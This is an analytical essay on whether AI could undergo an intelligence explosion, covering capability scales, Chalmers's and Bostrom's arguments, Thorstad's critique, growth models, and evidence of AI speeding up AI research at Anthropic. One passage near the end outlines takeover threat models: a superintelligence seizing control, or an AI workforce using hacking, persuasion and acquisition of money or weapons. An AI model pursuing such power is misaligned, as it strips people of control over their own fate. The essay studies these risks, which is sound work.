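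Even the order of models depends partly on the choice of benchmarks. Claude models do better than the index predicts on the coding test SWE-bench Verified, and some do worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves and entering them separately would double its weight. Chilson and Schwitzgebel raise this weighting problem for any single scale of intelligence, and they point out that intelligence can't grow exponentially unless it has a linear order.

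### METR's time horizon

METR measures a system's time horizon by timing skilled people on a range of software and research tasks, having the system attempt the same tasks, and fitting a curve to its chance of success as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

Time has a natural zero and meaningful ratios, so a two-hour horizon is twice as long as a one-hour horizon. But this is a ratio of task lengths, and a person who can manage a two-month project is not obviously twice as intelligent as one who can manage a one-month project.

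Ho and colleagues compared horizons with their capability scores and found a close relationship:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 · C − 4.58)

Each unit of capability therefore multiplies the horizon by 40. The best models' scores rose by about 0.55 units a year, which corresponds to a 7.6-fold yearly increase in the horizon. The same progress is linear on one scale and exponential on the other, as in chess. The close fit suggests that the two measures rank models in much the same order, but it isn't evidence for one scale over the other.

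Either measure of capability gives the same strength for the feedback loop. Suppose each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) makes research about 10 per cent more productive. If capability is measured as e^ECI, the two elasticities are 6.5 and 0.1, and their product is 0.65. If the time horizon doubles every five points, using the horizon as capability instead changes the elasticities to about 0.9 and 0.72, but their product is still 0.65.

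The horizon can also become infinite while the system's abilities are still limited. Suppose an AI system makes a fatal mistake on average once in every ten hours' worth of human work. Its horizon is then about seven hours, and halving the rate of mistakes doubles it to fourteen. If the system learned to notice and fix every such mistake, its chance of success would no longer fall with the length of the task, and its horizon would have no limit. A graph of the horizon would then show a finite-time singularity, even if the only change was that the system had learned to check its work.

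## The argument from rising productivity to an intelligence explosion

An AI company that gets ten times as much research out of each chip has learned something about productivity. To conclude that intelligence is exploding, it needs further premises. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. An AI system's intelligence is its productivity in AI research.
2. Under the conditions in the growth models, this productivity grows at a rising rate.
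3. A large rise in this productivity is a large rise in general intelligence.
4. A rise of that size gives AI the powers people expect from an intelligence explosion, such as designing machines that no person could design, or deciding what happens to humanity.

You can make premise 1 true by defining "intelligence" that way. Premise 2 then roughly matches the software models, in which productivity accelerates if r is above one. But the definition doesn't support premise 3. Suppose a better algorithm lets the same chips run 1,000 copies of a system instead of one. By this definition the system's intelligence may have risen a thousandfold, but each copy gives the same answers as before and is no better at diagnosing a patient or negotiating a treaty.

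Alternatively, you can start from a broad definition, such as ability at all intellectual tasks, which is closer to what Good meant. Premise 3 is then hardly necessary. But premise 1 is no longer true by definition, and premise 2 has to be the claim that general ability grows at a rising rate. The estimates of r don't show this, because they relate research effort to the efficiency of chess programs, computer vision and similar software.

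Aghion and colleagues took a middle course by defining intelligence as productivity at all cognitive tasks. This definition makes premise 3 much easier to accept. However, they assumed an equation for how that productivity grows, and we can't tell from an estimate for chess software whether the equation holds for law or medicine.

If "intelligence" is defined narrowly, as research productivity, premises 3 and 4 still need to be argued for. Premise 2 lacks support if the definition is broad, meaning general ability. The argument looks stronger than it is if it switches from the narrow definition to the broad one halfway through.

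### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) describes three steps to superintelligence. People build AI as intelligent as an average human, then AI more intelligent than any human, and then AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others. His argument applies only if no disaster, deliberate ban or other obstacle stops intelligent systems from using their abilities to create others.

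For simplicity, Chalmers assumes that some measure assigns a value of intelligence to every system. The measure depends only on behaviour, so it doesn't matter whether a machine is conscious. He also treats speed and intelligence as separate, so a machine that only runs faster is not more intelligent. This conflicts with premise 1, because a machine that thinks ten times as fast can do up to ten times as much research. Chalmers distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion" and from a "population explosion" in the number of AI researchers. Running AI more efficiently could contribute to a speed or population explosion without any gain in intelligence.

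His own example shows how much the distinction matters, because the explosion in it comes almost entirely from speed. Each machine needs two years of its own subjective time to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent. The first generation takes two years, the next takes one, and so on, so infinitely many generations fit into four years. After ten generations, about a day and a half before the four years are up, the machines are 1,000 times as fast but only 2.6 times as intelligent. If they never got faster, a thousandfold gain in intelligence would take 73 generations, or 146 years.

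Chalmers supports the last of his three steps with what he calls the proportionality thesis, which is that a system's skill at designing intelligent systems always rises in proportion to its own intelligence. If a machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer, it should be able to design a machine at least 10 per cent more intelligent than itself.

In a reply to 26 commentaries, also called *The Singularity*, Chalmers addressed the AI researcher Drew McDermott's objection that a series of ever smaller improvements can approach a limit. For example, if successive generations gain 10 per cent, 5 per cent, 2.5 per cent and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent. Chalmers replied that his argument requires every step to be at least some minimum size, so shrinking steps would make a premise false but leave the logic valid. This is correct, but it means the argument depends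 heavily on the proportionality thesis. It also shows that his argument is about reaching a level of intelligence, so equal steps would be enough even if growth never accelerated, provided that the generations were short.

Chalmers supports the thesis with the example of the computer pioneer Alan Turing. He says the difference in design ability between Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important.

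Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, before researchers had used up the easy improvements. Someone who doubts the explosion can accept that returns were high then and still expect them to fall over many rounds of self-improvement. Thorstad also objects that the example doesn't distinguish intelligence from design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers.

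Chalmers could restate the thesis in terms of design ability alone. Thorstad replies that the systems Turing designed had no obvious design ability, and that the gap between Turing and an average person may not have been small, since Turing designed a computer.

The reply about Turing's machines is weaker now that AI does some design work. Ord's examples are a more efficient method for multiplying matrices, found with AI in 2022, and code for new AI systems. But the objection about confusing two abilities still holds, and it shows the gap between premises 1 and 3. If better designers build still better designers, that supports premise 2, but it doesn't show that they also get better at everything else.

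### Bostrom's recalcitrance model

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the process into an equation in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

rate of change of intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Bostrom uses "optimization power" to mean design effort weighted by its quality, whereas Yudkowsky measures it in bits. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to raise intelligence by one unit. If optimization power is proportional to the system's intelligence, I, and recalcitrance is constant, intelligence grows exponentially. To get an explosion, Bostrom assumes that recalcitrance falls in proportion to 1/I.

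He bases this on Moore's law and past improvements in software. Suppose that people working with constant effort double a system's capacity every 18 months. Each doubling adds twice as much as the one before, so the effort per unit must be halving each time. If the system then starts to help, at first contributing as much effort as the people do, growth follows this equation, with time in months and I starting at 1:

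dI/dt = 0.0385 · (1 + I) · I

Intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite after 18, which matches the figures Thorstad gives for Bostrom's model.

The table shows what happens with other assumptions about recalcitrance. It also gives the equivalent value of β in the ideas production function, with λ equal to one.

| Recalcitrance | Equivalent β | Time to double | Time to grow a thousandfold |
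|---|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/I (Bostrom) | 0 | 7.5 months | 18 months |
| Falls as 1/I^0.2 | 0.8 | 9.8 months | 7 years |
| Constant | 1 | 10.5 months | 13 years |
| Rises in proportion to I | 2 | 15.4 months | 2,100 years |

Bostrom's assumption is therefore extreme. It implies that further percentage gains never get harder to find, which makes the return to research infinite. An explosion also occurs under the much weaker assumption in the second row, where r is 1.25, but it takes years instead of months.

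Thorstad argues that Bostrom misreads the history, because intelligence has not kept up with hardware and the effort spent improving hardware has not been constant. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to sustain Moore's law rose eighteenfold. He concludes that recalcitrance has been rising, for hardware and even more for intelligence, and that Bostrom's model would then not produce even exponential growth.

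The eighteenfold increase doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because it measures the effort per doubling, while recalcitrance is the effort per unit. If the number of transistors doubled every two years over that period, it grew about three-million-fold, and so did the number added each year. The effort per added transistor therefore fell by a factor of about 165,000. In the ideas production function, β was about 0.2 and r about 5, the value that Davidson and colleagues' results for chips depend on. If intelligence were proportional to the number of transistors, or even to its square root, Bostrom's model would still predict an explosion.

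Thorstad's case therefore depends on his claim that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware. If intelligence is proportional to the logarithm of the number of transistors, each extra unit of intelligence takes more effort than the last, and growth eventually slows. The history of chips can't show which relationship is right, because it contains no measurements of intelligence.

Bostrom also gives specific reasons to expect low recalcitrance. After the first computer emulation of a human brain, developers could simplify it to run faster or emulate more people. They could train an AI on the whole Library of Congress, or run it on better hardware. Thorstad finds these gains plausible but sees no reason why they would continue for long enough. Humanity already has the Library of Congress, he notes, and its benefits have been limited. Finally, Bostrom suggests that a single software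 insight could produce superintelligence, or that AI could cross a threshold in general reasoning and then improve itself quickly. Thorstad says these suggestions merely restate the hope behind the hypothesis.

The same dilemma applies to this list. Faster emulations and more hardware are good reasons to expect higher productivity, but they wouldn't make any system a better thinker. The suggestions about insight and general reasoning concern intelligence itself, but they have the least evidence.

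### Who has to prove what

Thorstad argues that those who predict an intelligence explosion have the burden of proof, not that an explosion is impossible. He considers their claim extraordinary, meaning it has a low probability before we look at the evidence. Someone who starts at 1 per cent and finds evidence that is ten times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false should only move to about 9 per cent. On this view, a few suggestive considerations don't meet the burden of proof, and a model showing that an explosion could happen certainly doesn't.

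In a footnote, he also separates the hypothesis from "a variety of weaker economic claims" that he considers highly contentious but worth taking seriously. His argument that nobody has justified a claim about general intelligence is therefore compatible with an economist's finding that output or research labour could explode. His points about harder ideas and bottlenecks, however, apply to both claims.

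A commenter on *Summary*, a forum post about Thorstad's paper, questions the starting probability. Some analyses suggest that the world economy has grown hyperbolically over the very long run, and the commenter doesn't think it's extraordinary to expect an old pattern to continue. The commenter admits that hyperbolic economic growth wouldn't imply a singularity in intelligence, but says that if the economy did start growing that way, a very large increase in intelligence would seem a "boring" prediction.

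The second half of this is more convincing than the first. The long-run pattern has not been a good guide recently, since American incomes have grown at a fairly steady 2 per cent a year for about 150 years. But the starting probability should depend on what else is happening, and Thorstad's 1 per cent would be hard to justify if AI had taken over most research and growth had clearly accelerated.

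### Replies that avoid defining intelligence

Chalmers avoids having to define intelligence. He uses G for any ability that helps a system create systems with more of that ability, and H for anything people care about, such as the ability to make scientific discoveries. If G amplifies itself and H rises with G, then H will rise too, whether or not either one counts as intelligence.

In his reply to the commentaries, Chalmers makes a similar point against the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who had objected that a human point of view will distort any measure of intelligence people devise. Chalmers says that such a measure would still capture something people care about, so a huge increase in it would matter enormously. He adds that critics who think intelligence is a matter of understanding can make the same argument about understanding instead.

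Using research productivity as G is a good answer to the objection that the argument fails without an agreed definition of intelligence, and it makes premise 1 unnecessary. But the argument still depends on premise 3, as a claim about how closely H follows G. Two abilities can rise together while one of them rises very little. For example, if H is proportional to G^0.1, a thousandfold increase in G only roughly doubles H.

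We can't infer much about AI from correlations between human abilities. An excellent human researcher is usually good at many other things, but developers built chess programs that beat every human player and can do nothing else.

The same forum commenter who questioned Thorstad's starting probability makes another point, about harder ideas. In a blog post about his paper, Thorstad had written that if each doubling of intelligence is harder than the last, the pace of doubling must slow even when AI does all the research. This is wrong, as the models with r above one show, because the research output of AI systems can grow faster than the difficulty. (The commenter notes that the paper itself avoids the mistake.)

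The commenter thinks the best case for an intelligence explosion is economic. If spending on AI research lowers the cost of a researcher-year of AI labour far enough and fast enough, effective research could grow hyperbolically. This could lead to rapid increases in intelligence, "however one measures that".

This version is better than the one with four premises because it relies on the claim that a great deal of research would raise intelligence, rather than equating productivity with intelligence. That empirical claim is plausible, since AI systems have so far become more capable through research. But the rise in intelligence could be small. If each further step in intelligence takes ten times as much research as the last, a millionfold increase in research yields only six steps.

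Ord thinks models of a "labour explosion" give something of a lower bound, but the bound is on how much useful work an AI workforce can do, which is not the same as how intelligent it is.

Suppose a month of research could double the number of copies a company can run. By the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite, one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index is worth 16 to 35 per cent more copies, so a doubling is worth between two and five points. If the same month could instead raise the systems' score by only one point, the company would do better to keep making them cheaper to run. A labour explosion could then go on for some time without any increase in intelligence, even if it were perfectly managed.

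This probably wouldn't continue indefinitely. Savings get harder to find, and cheaper training also makes more capable models affordable. That is a reason to expect intelligence to rise, but it doesn't model how fast. Ord himself says an "important gap" remains because the efficiency models don't model an actual intelligence explosion.

### When only research ability accelerates

A model by Cunningham and colleagues tests premise 3 directly. It splits capabilities into narrow ones, which help to improve algorithms, and broad ones, which raise economic output. Better algorithms raise both, but only the narrow ones feed back into research.

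Whether algorithmic efficiency accelerates therefore depends only on whether E, the response of the pace of progress to efficiency, is above one, and not on broad capabilities. Even if efficiency accelerates, broad capabilities won't if their superelasticity is too negative, which can happen when better algorithms raise them less and less.

Suppose, for example, that E is 1.1 and narrow capability is proportional to efficiency, A. Broad capability also requires data about messy, real-world work, D, and it is hard to substitute one for the other:

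broad capability = 2 / (1/A + 1/D)

D stays at 1, and A starts at 1 with a relative growth rate of 100 per cent a year.

| Year | Narrow capability | Its growth rate | Broad capability | Its growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 9.3 | 125% | 1.81 | 12% |
| 4 | 165 | 167% | 1.99 | 1% |
| 6 | 9,500 | 250% | 2.00 | 0.03% |

Narrow capability approaches infinity as year 10 nears, while broad capability never more than doubles. If intelligence means productivity in AI research, the growth in narrow capability is a full intelligence explosion. But the AI's ability to run a hospital would improve at first and then barely change.

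The numbers are invented, but Cunningham and colleagues think narrow capabilities are more likely to accelerate in the near term than broad ones. They expect the acceleration to be strongest where a computer can check the results, as in software, mathematics and games. It would still have effects outside AI companies. They imagine new materials from computational chemistry and solutions to old mathematical puzzles, while progress in less self-contained fields is slow.

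Ord reaches a similar conclusion about efficiency. He says it isn't clear that current designs and training methods would succeed, even with unlimited effective compute, on tasks with no clean way to score the answers. Efficiency could then grow without limit and still not produce a system that is more capable than people in every domain.

The clean split between two kinds of capability is the weakest part of the model, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. AI research involves tuning programs against a score, but also choosing which questions to work on, judging ambiguous results, and deciding what the systems should be able to do. The last three look much more like the broad kind of capability.

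Suppose that research needs broad capability, and that the E of 1.1 in the example consists of 0.5 from the direct effect of existing algorithms on new discoveries and 0.6 from capability. If broad capability initially rises by only half a per cent for each 1 per cent gain in efficiency, the 0.6 becomes 0.3. E is then 0.8, so research doesn't accelerate.

So premises 2 and 3 are in tension. If AI research requires only narrow skills, it is easier to accelerate, but the acceleration is weak evidence of rising general intelligence. If it requires broad ability, an acceleration would be good evidence of rising general intelligence but is harder to start.

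Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system might still discover a way to learn from very little data, or to keep learning while in use. In the example, this would be like a sudden increase in D, and broad capability could then start to catch up. It is uncertain whether narrow research ability is enough to make such a discovery, and this can't be determined from the model.

### Would human-level researchers be enough?

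Premise 4 is about consequences, which some people think don't depend on intelligence rising at all. The forum commenter concedes that economic arguments can't show that AI will be orders of magnitude smarter than people. But the commenter says that if AI supplies orders of magnitude more intellectual labour than people do, that "does a great deal of work" for practical purposes.

History supports this up to a point, since every existing technology came from minds of human ability. If AI researchers no cleverer than people thought 100 times as fast, they could do a century's worth of thinking in a year, though they would often have to wait for experiments. They might well invent things that look superhuman to us, as a modern phone would have looked to people in 1926.

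Ord thinks a simple speed-up could be dangerous even without a rising growth rate or a singularity. If AI made AI research ten times as fast and changed nothing else about it, each year would bring a decade of progress at today's pace. A company six months behind the leader would then trail by what now takes five years, which could encourage a winner-take-all race. Safety research and public debate would also have less time to respond to each new system.

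A vast workforce might even count as a more intelligent system, if a whole community can be intelligent. Hanson had objected to Chalmers that human intelligence is growing anyway, through rising IQ scores and cultural development, so superintelligence would arrive eventually without AI. Chalmers answered that this growth is far too slow. IQ scores rise by about three points a decade, which is 90 points in 300 years. Hanson himself observes that communities took about 100,000 years to improve by as much as the difference between a mouse and a human. Cheap AI labour might remove this objection by making cultural development much faster. But Good's claim was about machines that are individually far cleverer than people, and the growth of a community doesn't establish that such machines will exist.

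More labour of the same quality may not be enough for some things, such as solving a problem that needs an idea no human could have. A larger workforce also doesn't automatically outmanoeuvre its opponents, who may have AI workforces of their own.

The disagreement about how long an explosion has to last depends on the same point. Another commenter on the forum post asked why Thorstad requires sustained growth when a few days of it might be enough. Thorstad replied that a short burst would be like population growth from 1800 to 2000, which was impressive but not a break in history. The commenter answered that the break comes when people are no longer the smartest agents in the world and no longer control their own fate.

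The commenter is right that the break could come well before AI is 1,000 times as intelligent as people, if that comparison means anything. But this threshold is still a level of intelligence, so unlimited copies of a system slightly less capable than the best humans would never cross it, however productive they were. People could also lose control of their fate without AI crossing it, for example if companies and governments handed most decisions to AI because its labour was much cheaper.

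In Bostrom's original argument that AI could cause a catastrophe, a superintelligence has "cognitive superpowers" that let it take control of the world. More recent arguments, such as one by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, rely on more ordinary abilities, including hacking, persuading people and acquiring money or weapons. A large AI workforce could plausibly have all of these abilities without being superhuman. Thorstad accepts that such arguments don't depend on an intelligence explosion, but says they require a much more detailed account of how these abilities would together lead to a permanent loss of human control, especially if the abilities develop slowly enough for people to react.

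Superhuman intelligence would not guarantee those powers either. Ord points out that even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world. It could lose a game rigged against it and might fail to predict a chaotic system. An explosion could also stop well below perfect reasoning because of limits in chips, algorithms or training data. A machine far more intelligent than any person might still depend on laboratories, factories and the people who run them.

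## How much AI has raised the productivity of AI research

AI companies have used AI to help build AI long enough for economists to try to measure the feedback loop. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues made a rough first attempt and concluded that the loop was getting stronger but probably still too weak to sustain an acceleration by itself. The least well-supported number in their calculation is how much more research a company gets done when its AI improves. There is a lot of evidence about AI and productivity, but most of it is only indirect evidence for that number.

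### A condition with three terms

Cunningham and colleagues multiply three elasticities. Efficiency accelerates by itself if:

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

The return to research is r, as in the basic model. The second term is the percentage by which research effort rises when AI becomes 1 per cent more capable. Research effort here combines human researchers, AI researchers and experiments in one number. The third term is the percentage by which capability rises when algorithms become 1 per cent more efficient.

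In the basic model, AI labour rises one for one with efficiency, so the last two terms multiply to one and only r matters. When the three terms are separate, a company could have an r of 2 and still not accelerate because better models did little for its research.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate the first term by dividing the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research inputs. According to a 2024 estimate, efficiency triples every year. Staff and computing power at the leading companies also roughly tripled every year, so the ratio is 1. The third term is about 6.5 if capability is measured as the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

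On that scale, the second term is roughly the percentage of extra research effort per point on the index. The condition becomes:

1 × (extra research effort per point) × 6.5 > 1

The threshold is therefore 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15 per cent more productive.

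To compare this with experience, Cunningham and colleagues start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time there was no conclusive evidence that AI sped up engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more, and Anthropic's researchers have reported that AI raises their output about fourfold. The average gain per point is then:

ln 4 / 16 = 0.087, or about 9%

The table shows the same calculation for other uplifts.

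| Uplift over 16 points | Extra research effort per point | Product of the three terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 2% | 0.14 |
| 2 times | 4% | 0.28 |
| 4 times | 9% | 0.56 |
| 12 times | 16% | 1.01 |

So even if the fourfold figure is right, the loop had only a little more than half the strength it needed.

Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely too high. The figure is the researchers' own estimate and covers only the human part of research. If human work and experiments count equally, a fourfold uplift in human work only doubles total research effort, or 4 per cent a point. The calculation also mixes models, because the researchers were describing their work with Claude Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8.

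But 9 per cent is an average over the whole period, and the latest points are probably worth more than the early ones. Going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2, because those early models were hardly any use to them. Suppose the uplift reached only 1.3 after the first eight points and then rose to 4 over the next eight. The later points would be worth 14 per cent each, just below the threshold.

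### How much depends on guesses

In a METR note about the paper, two of its authors call the calibration "very loose" and say the link from capability to algorithmic progress is the most uncertain one. The first term is also uncertain, because published estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows vary a lot, and the threshold depends on which one is used. In the table, research inputs triple every year and the third term stays at 6.5.

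| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Extra research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (initial training, small models) | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold (initial training, frontier models) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold (the value they use) | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (all stages of development) | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold (all stages, a newer estimate) | 2.1 | 7% |

In the last row, the fourfold uplift would be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. The conclusion that the loop is too weak therefore depends on which estimate of past progress is right as well as how useful AI is to researchers.

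The growth of research inputs is also a guess, because nobody outside the companies knows how they divide their spending. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Suppose inference made up 5 per cent of a company's research spending and grew 100-fold in a year, while everything else tripled. Research inputs would then have grown about 3.6-fold, the return to research would be 0.86, and the threshold would rise to 18 per cent. (The shortcut of dividing growth rates would also stop working if the feedback loop took off.)

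A second way to estimate how research effort responds to capability gives a very different answer. If a company spends its research budget as efficiently as possible, the share it spends on an input equals the elasticity of research effort to that input. If AI researchers are counted as K · C^γ, the response to capability is γ multiplied by the share of the budget that goes to inference for research. With γ between 0.15 and 0.3, a 5 per cent share gives a response of only 0.8 to 1.5 per cent per point. For the response to reach 15 per cent, inference would have to take up about half of all research spending with the higher γ, and slightly more than all of it with the lower γ.

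The two methods' estimates differ by a factor of at least six. The researchers may be overestimating their uplift, the old estimates behind γ may not apply to current models, or companies may have been spending far less on AI labour than it was worth. OpenAI's 100-fold increase fits the last explanation quite well, but would also fit a sudden improvement in what coding agents can do.

### Trials and surveys

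The cleanest evidence on how much AI raises productivity comes from a randomised trial that is now out of date. Between February and June 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers work on their own projects and randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent (METR, 2026). The developers had overestimated the time savings from AI by about 40 percentage points.

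METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten who had taken part before, tasks took 18 per cent less time with AI, which makes them about 1.2 times as fast. For the 47 new developers, tasks took 4 per cent less time. Both confidence intervals include zero.

By then many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, which made the trial hard to run. Between 30 and 50 per cent said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks for which METR had not allowed AI. Some also worked on something else while an agent was running, so their recorded hours were unreliable.

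METR thinks the results probably understate the speed-up and are only very weak evidence of its size. This seems right, since the tasks that dropped out of the trial were the ones where AI helped most. A trial from early 2025 is also weak evidence about the agents of late 2026.

Surveys avoid this problem but rely on people's judgement. From February to April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics and researchers. The median respondent said that AI made their work three times as fast, but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR phrased the question. One reason for the difference is that people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might have AI build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, even though the dashboard adds little to the project.

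Value is much closer to what the second term of the condition requires. One question was how many copies of the respondent, without AI, the team would have to hire instead, which is almost a definition of researcher-equivalents.

Respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected this multiple to reach 2.5 by March 2027. If the models they used improved by the same 16 points between March 2025 and March 2026, the multiple grew by about 3 per cent per point.

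Even these answers may be too high. METR's own staff, who know how badly people misjudged their speed in the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see the public output of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. The sample is also not representative, because only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied.

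### What AI companies report

In a March 2026 poll of 130 employees on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic calls the estimate plausible but expects that the true uplift was somewhat lower.

Other figures from Anthropic look even larger. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic merged, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

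Some of the extra work would never have happened without AI. In April 2026, Claude produced over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge thought this would have taken a person four years. This doesn't mean Anthropic gained four years of research, because nobody had considered the work worth four years of an engineer's time.

Anthropic also tests how well its models do pieces of research by themselves. In one test, a model has to speed up code that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 made the code three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. But a computer can check every attempt at this kind of task. Cunningham and colleagues report that models also beat people on other optimisation problems when the people have 8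 to 40 hours, but that models still fail most complex debugging problems.

Agents do worse when the easy improvements are gone, as the apple-picking model predicts. Cunningham and colleagues describe a later METR study in which agents worked on the same small language model as in the public training contest. Human contributors needed about $2,500 worth of labour for each 1 per cent improvement. The agents found some improvements cheaply but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars.

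Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed various models the work up to that point, and had another Claude model judge whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time. This shows improvement between models, but not that Mythos Preview has better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when the researchers had made a poor choice.

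In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI. As Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*, the scale runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "leads" a task if it can do most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. In more than 90 per cent of the work, it either led or did large parts under close direction. It was not fully autonomous in any area.

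Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges there is no standard method for such measurements and that it is risky to have AI evaluate work done by AI.

A rise from 1 to 26 per cent in six months is remarkable, but it's hard to convert into a productivity uplift. If AI did 26 per cent of the hours in every project and needed no supervision, the same staff could finish about 35 per cent more projects. But people still supervise that work, which lowers the gain, and AI also speeds up much of the other 74 per cent, which raises it. The same index value could therefore correspond to quite different uplifts.

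### From code to products

Code is an intermediate product. A company writes it to release software or, in AI research, to run experiments and train models. If the other steps don't speed up, code output rises much more than the output of software releases, experiments and trained models.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling productivity with AI. The company measured productivity by the number of pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) each engineer got merged per month. That number had roughly doubled by April 2026.

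He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI, and adjusted for general trends using coworkers whose AI use had not changed. Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer started using AI and kept rising with experience. With the strictest adjustment for trends, it reached 1.5 times the original level. Pull requests got larger, so developers were not simply splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase.

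The extra work fell on code reviewers, who each handled about twice as many pull requests. Automated review soon covered more pull requests than human review did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. The number of changes that developers later had to undo stayed flat, so there is no sign so far that quality fell. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools and encouraged people to experiment, so He and colleagues regard the gain as closer to an upper bound than to a typical result.

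Merged code did increase at this company, but that may not be typical. The publisher O'Reilly reports data from CircleCI, whose software automatically builds and tests code. The number of these automated runs rose by 59 per cent, but the median team's runs on the main branch, the version of the code that goes into products, fell by 7 per cent. Only 70.8 per cent of builds succeeded, the lowest rate in five years.

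Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a similar gap in September 2026. AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. Amdahl's law can explain the gap. If writing code is 36 per cent of the work behind a release and becomes 2.8 times as fast, while the rest takes as long as before, a team can make 30 per cent more releases.

The gap is even wider for the economy as a whole. Yotzov and co-authors surveyed about 5,000 executives. Most had seen no effect on productivity, and on average they expected AI to raise their firm's output by only 0.8 per cent over the next three years. These answers are good evidence that AI had not yet changed most businesses, but most businesses are not software companies, and few use AI as heavily as an AI company does.

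AI's effect on the productivity of AI research is probably somewhere between its effect on coding and its effect on releasing software. Waiting for experiments slows research, and human review can too. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), a mathematical model of the feedback loop, points out that people can stay heavily involved without weakening the loop much, provided that they evaluate and use AI's contributions efficiently.

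### A faster pace at Anthropic

The most direct approach is to measure how fast AI is improving, rather than code or productivity. As of September 2026, Anthropic had found no sustained twofold acceleration in its own progress. Two months later, METR published the results of an investigation for which it had access to confidential information at the company. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's central estimate is that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR thinks that AI's contribution to research probably explains most of the increase.

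The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic's September report on Claude Opus 5.5 had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. The later estimate also includes models that Anthropic has not released. Based on released models alone, one could still argue that there was a single jump with Mythos Preview and that the pace did not otherwise change.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

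A doubled pace would be a large change, but it does not imply that the feedback loop has passed the threshold. The threshold is about what would happen if outside inputs stopped growing, and they have not stopped. In the three-term model, suppose that staff, experiments and training compute all keep growing at steady rates. Feedback with a product p below one then makes capability grow faster, until it settles at:

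pace with feedback = pace without feedback / (1 − p)

If p is 0.5, the pace doubles and then levels off. Speed-ups of 1.3 and 3, the ends of METR's interval, correspond to p values of 0.23 and 0.67. So a feedback loop roughly as strong as Cunningham and colleagues estimated could eventually produce the acceleration that METR found without being self-sustaining. But the pace might still be rising, in which case p could be higher, possibly above one. One doubling isn't enough to tell these cases apart. A further rise in the pace would be more informative, especially if staff and compute were growing more slowly by then.

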